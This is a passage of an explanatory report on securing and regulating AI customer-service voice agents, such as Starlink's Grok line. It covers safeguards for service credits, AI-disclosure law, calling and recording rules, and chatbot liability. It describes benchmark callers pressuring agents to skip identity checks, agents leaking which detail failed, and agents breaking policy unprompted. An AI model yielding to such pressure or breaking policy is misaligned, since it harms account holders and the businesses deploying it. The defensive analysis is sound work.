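An agent that can change accounts will attract people who want to change accounts that aren't theirs. *Aegis* (2026), a study of voice agent security, lists bypassed identity checks and leaks of private information among the main risks. Recognising customers by voice is unreliable, because recordings and AI-generated copies of a person's voice can defeat the check (*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

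In *VAmoS Bench*, an earlier test by the same company as the electricity test, 11 voice agents took calls about bank cards. None used a Grok model. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the caller put pressure on the agent, for example to skip a required step. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers they hadn't verified. But an agent that refused would still tell the caller which detail was wrong, which can help an impostor on the next attempt.

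For the electricity test, Meyer and colleagues changed the software to prevent this. Their identity tool returns only whether the details match and how many attempts remain, so the agent has no information to leak, though it can still guess. The tool locks after three failures, and no account tool works until the check succeeds. The agents respected this restriction on 99.0% of calls, much better than they did on the account changes themselves.

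Agents also break rules when nobody pressures them to. In *EVA-Bench*, the share of conversations in which judges found policy violations was 24.6 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models than for other designs. This may be partly because speech-to-speech models complete more conversations and so have more chances to break a rule.

Callers to Starlink's Grok line no longer need a phone number linked to an account. This makes sense for sales, since new customers don't have accounts, but it also removes a check on callers who ask for account changes. The check was weak because callers can fake the number they appear to call from. xAI didn't explain in its launch announcement how the agent confirms that a caller owns an account. There also appears to be no public test of whether callers can talk Think Fast 1.0 into breaking a policy.

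### Safeguards for a service credit

A business can limit most of these risks in its own software, whichever model it uses. The table shows how this could work for a customer who asks for a $15 credit after an outage. The times and dollar limits are illustrative.

| Safeguard | What the business does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Locks the billing tools until the account number, name and one more detail match | About 30 seconds, and some genuine customers fail |
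| Spending limit | Rejects credits above $20 a call or $40 a year for each account | No time on most calls, but larger credits need a person |
| Confirmation | Prepares the credit, then requires a spoken yes or a code sent to the customer's phone | 10 seconds for a yes, up to a minute for a code |
| Written receipt | Sends a text message once the billing system has recorded the credit | Almost nothing |
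| Transfer | Passes the caller to a person after two failed attempts | Staff time and a lower containment rate |
| Log review | Compares what the agent told callers with what the tools did | Staff time, but none for callers |

The identity check works best if it also controls which account the agent can change. The `issue_credit` tool shown earlier lets the model fill in the account number. A safer version leaves that field out, and the software applies the credit to the account the caller has verified. The model then can't credit a different account, even if it mishears a number later in the call or the caller persuades it to try. Meyer and colleagues built their tools this way.

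Strict checks also lock out genuine customers. If the agent has a 14.4% chance of mishearing each of three details and errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.856³ ≈ 63% of the time. About 0.37³ ≈ 5% of genuine callers would then fail three times in a row and need a person. In practice, errors won't be independent, because a caller with a poor line or an unfamiliar accent will have the same trouble on every attempt. Accepting names that sound alike, as the electricity test did, lets more of these callers through but also makes it slightly easier for an impostor to pass.

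A spending limit has to count earlier credits as well as the current one. If the only limit were $20 a call, someone could phone ten times and collect $200. A limit also catches some mishearings. If the caller asked for $15 and the model heard $50, the software would reject the credit.

Asking customers to confirm a change aloud protects them only if the model doesn't skip that step. It can't skip the step if the software requires a code from the customer's phone. But a Starlink customer whose internet is down and who has no mobile signal would struggle to receive one, so a business might require codes only for refunds, address changes and replacement hardware. Mistakes with these can cost more to fix than a wrong $15 credit, for example when a router is sent to a stranger.

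The written receipt helps customers catch false confirmations. The billing system triggers it, so a customer who hears "I've added that credit" but gets no message has a reason to call back.

Transfers to a person are the main cost in containment. In the electricity test, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones. No task required a transfer, and the angry callers had no instruction to ask for one. At $5 of staff time per transfer, raising the transfer rate by five percentage points would cost an average of 25 cents per call. An identity check and a spoken yes add about 40 seconds to a call, which costs 3 cents at Think Fast 1.0's price.

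The business can review call logs to find mistakes that its other safeguards missed. Software can flag every call in which the agent promised a credit but no tool call succeeded, and people can check a random sample of the rest. If reviewers find no wrong actions in 300 random calls, the business can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Listening to 300 seven-minute calls takes 35 hours. Reviewers only find errors after they happen, so the business also needs a way to reverse them and tell the customer.

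### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A 2026 amendment postponed only certain parts of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a voice agent should say explicitly at the start of a phone call that it is an AI. Calling itself an "assistant", playing a special tone or relying on a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The agent should also say it is an AI whenever a caller asks. Reminders during the call are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include complaints handling and conversations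 with elderly people. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The duty under Article 50 will often fall on the business rather than on xAI. The European Commission treats a company as the provider if it develops an AI system in-house and uses it under its own name. A shop that builds its phone agent on Think Fast 1.0 probably qualifies. Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, only to systems built on them, but xAI could still be a provider if it supplies a finished agent.

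Providers also have to mark AI-generated audio so that software can detect it. That duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

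In the United States the duty depends on the state.

- **Maine** has required disclosure since 24 September 2025 where a reasonable consumer could mistake the AI for a human. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that consumers have a limited right to sue. The law doesn't specify when in the conversation the disclosure must come, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.
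- **Utah** requires a seller to disclose its use of AI if the consumer asks, unless it has already done so clearly, as DLA Piper (2026) explains.
- **California** has a narrower law from 2019. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes it as covering only bots that knowingly deceive people to encourage a sale or influence an election. It applies to online communication, so an ordinary phone line probably falls outside it.
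- **Washington** has a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it covers AI companions and exempts systems used only for customer service, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

A business that tells every caller at the start that they are talking to an AI doesn't have to work out which disclosure rule applies. Starlink's agent does this, according to Tech Newsday, which quotes its greeting as "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok". That greeting would satisfy the rules in Maine and Utah, and it matches the wording the Commission recommends.

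### When the AI makes the call

US law is much stricter about calls that a business makes than about calls it receives. According to the FCC, the US telecom regulator, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act prohibits businesses from calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person has agreed beforehand or an exception applies. Similar limits cover mobile phones. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* quotes the reasoning, which is that no person is speaking. The ruling would therefore cover Think Fast 1.0, however natural it sounds.

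The Act lets people sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A business that used the model to call 1,000 people without their consent could owe at least $500,000.

Calls to a support line are different because the customer initiates them. A January 2026 federal appeals court decision supports this reading, although the case concerned a video rather than a support line. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that the court limited the relevant provisions to how a call is made or initiated. If an AI agent phones a customer back, the business is making the call, so the agent should first get the customer's agreement and record it.

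These rules could change. The FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them, and a business planning such calls should check whether the FCC has adopted them. Courts may also disagree with the 2024 ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Some district courts have since rejected the FCC's position on text messages, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims*.

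### Recording the call

Reviewing calls usually means recording them, which is governed by laws that predate AI. US federal law lets a business record a call if one party consents, which can be the business itself. California and roughly ten other states require everyone's consent for private conversations, and California lets callers sue for $5,000 per violation. A business with a national phone line can't reliably tell where a mobile caller is, so the safe course is to announce the recording on every call, before the caller gives any details. In the EU, a recording of a customer is personal data, so the business needs a legal basis for recording and must tell the caller.

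The AI company's access to the call is a separate problem. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google because its AI had listened to their calls to support customer service agents. A federal judge in California let the case proceed, treating the question as whether Google could use the calls for its own purposes, regardless of whether it had. xAI's promise not to store or train on such audio should help a business facing a similar claim, but it would still be safer for the opening announcement to mention that an outside AI company processes the call.

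### Who pays for a mistake?

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book a full-price flight and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

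The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind courts, even in Canada, but its reasoning fits a phone agent well. A caller has no web page in front of them to check, and the business chose to let the AI answer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, but a caller promised a credit may have no proof, though the business may have a recording.

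Katie Hass, who runs Utah's consumer protection division, similarly told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices. KSL also reported that a home warranty company paid a customer after its chatbot made a mistake, but only once a reporter had stepped in.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court also issued a preliminary injunction against xAI itself, after Grok's account on X made a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. In that case xAI was publishing Grok's words under its own product's name, but when a business uses the model on its own phone line, the customer's contract is with the business.

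These cases all concern wrong information. A wrong action may be easier for a customer to prove, because a cancelled plan or a changed address leaves a record in the company's systems. The business also chose the agent's tools and set its limits, so it would struggle to blame the model for a refund that its own software approved. Its contract with xAI determines whether it can recover the money. That question hardly matters to Starlink's customers, since the same group owns Starlink and xAI.
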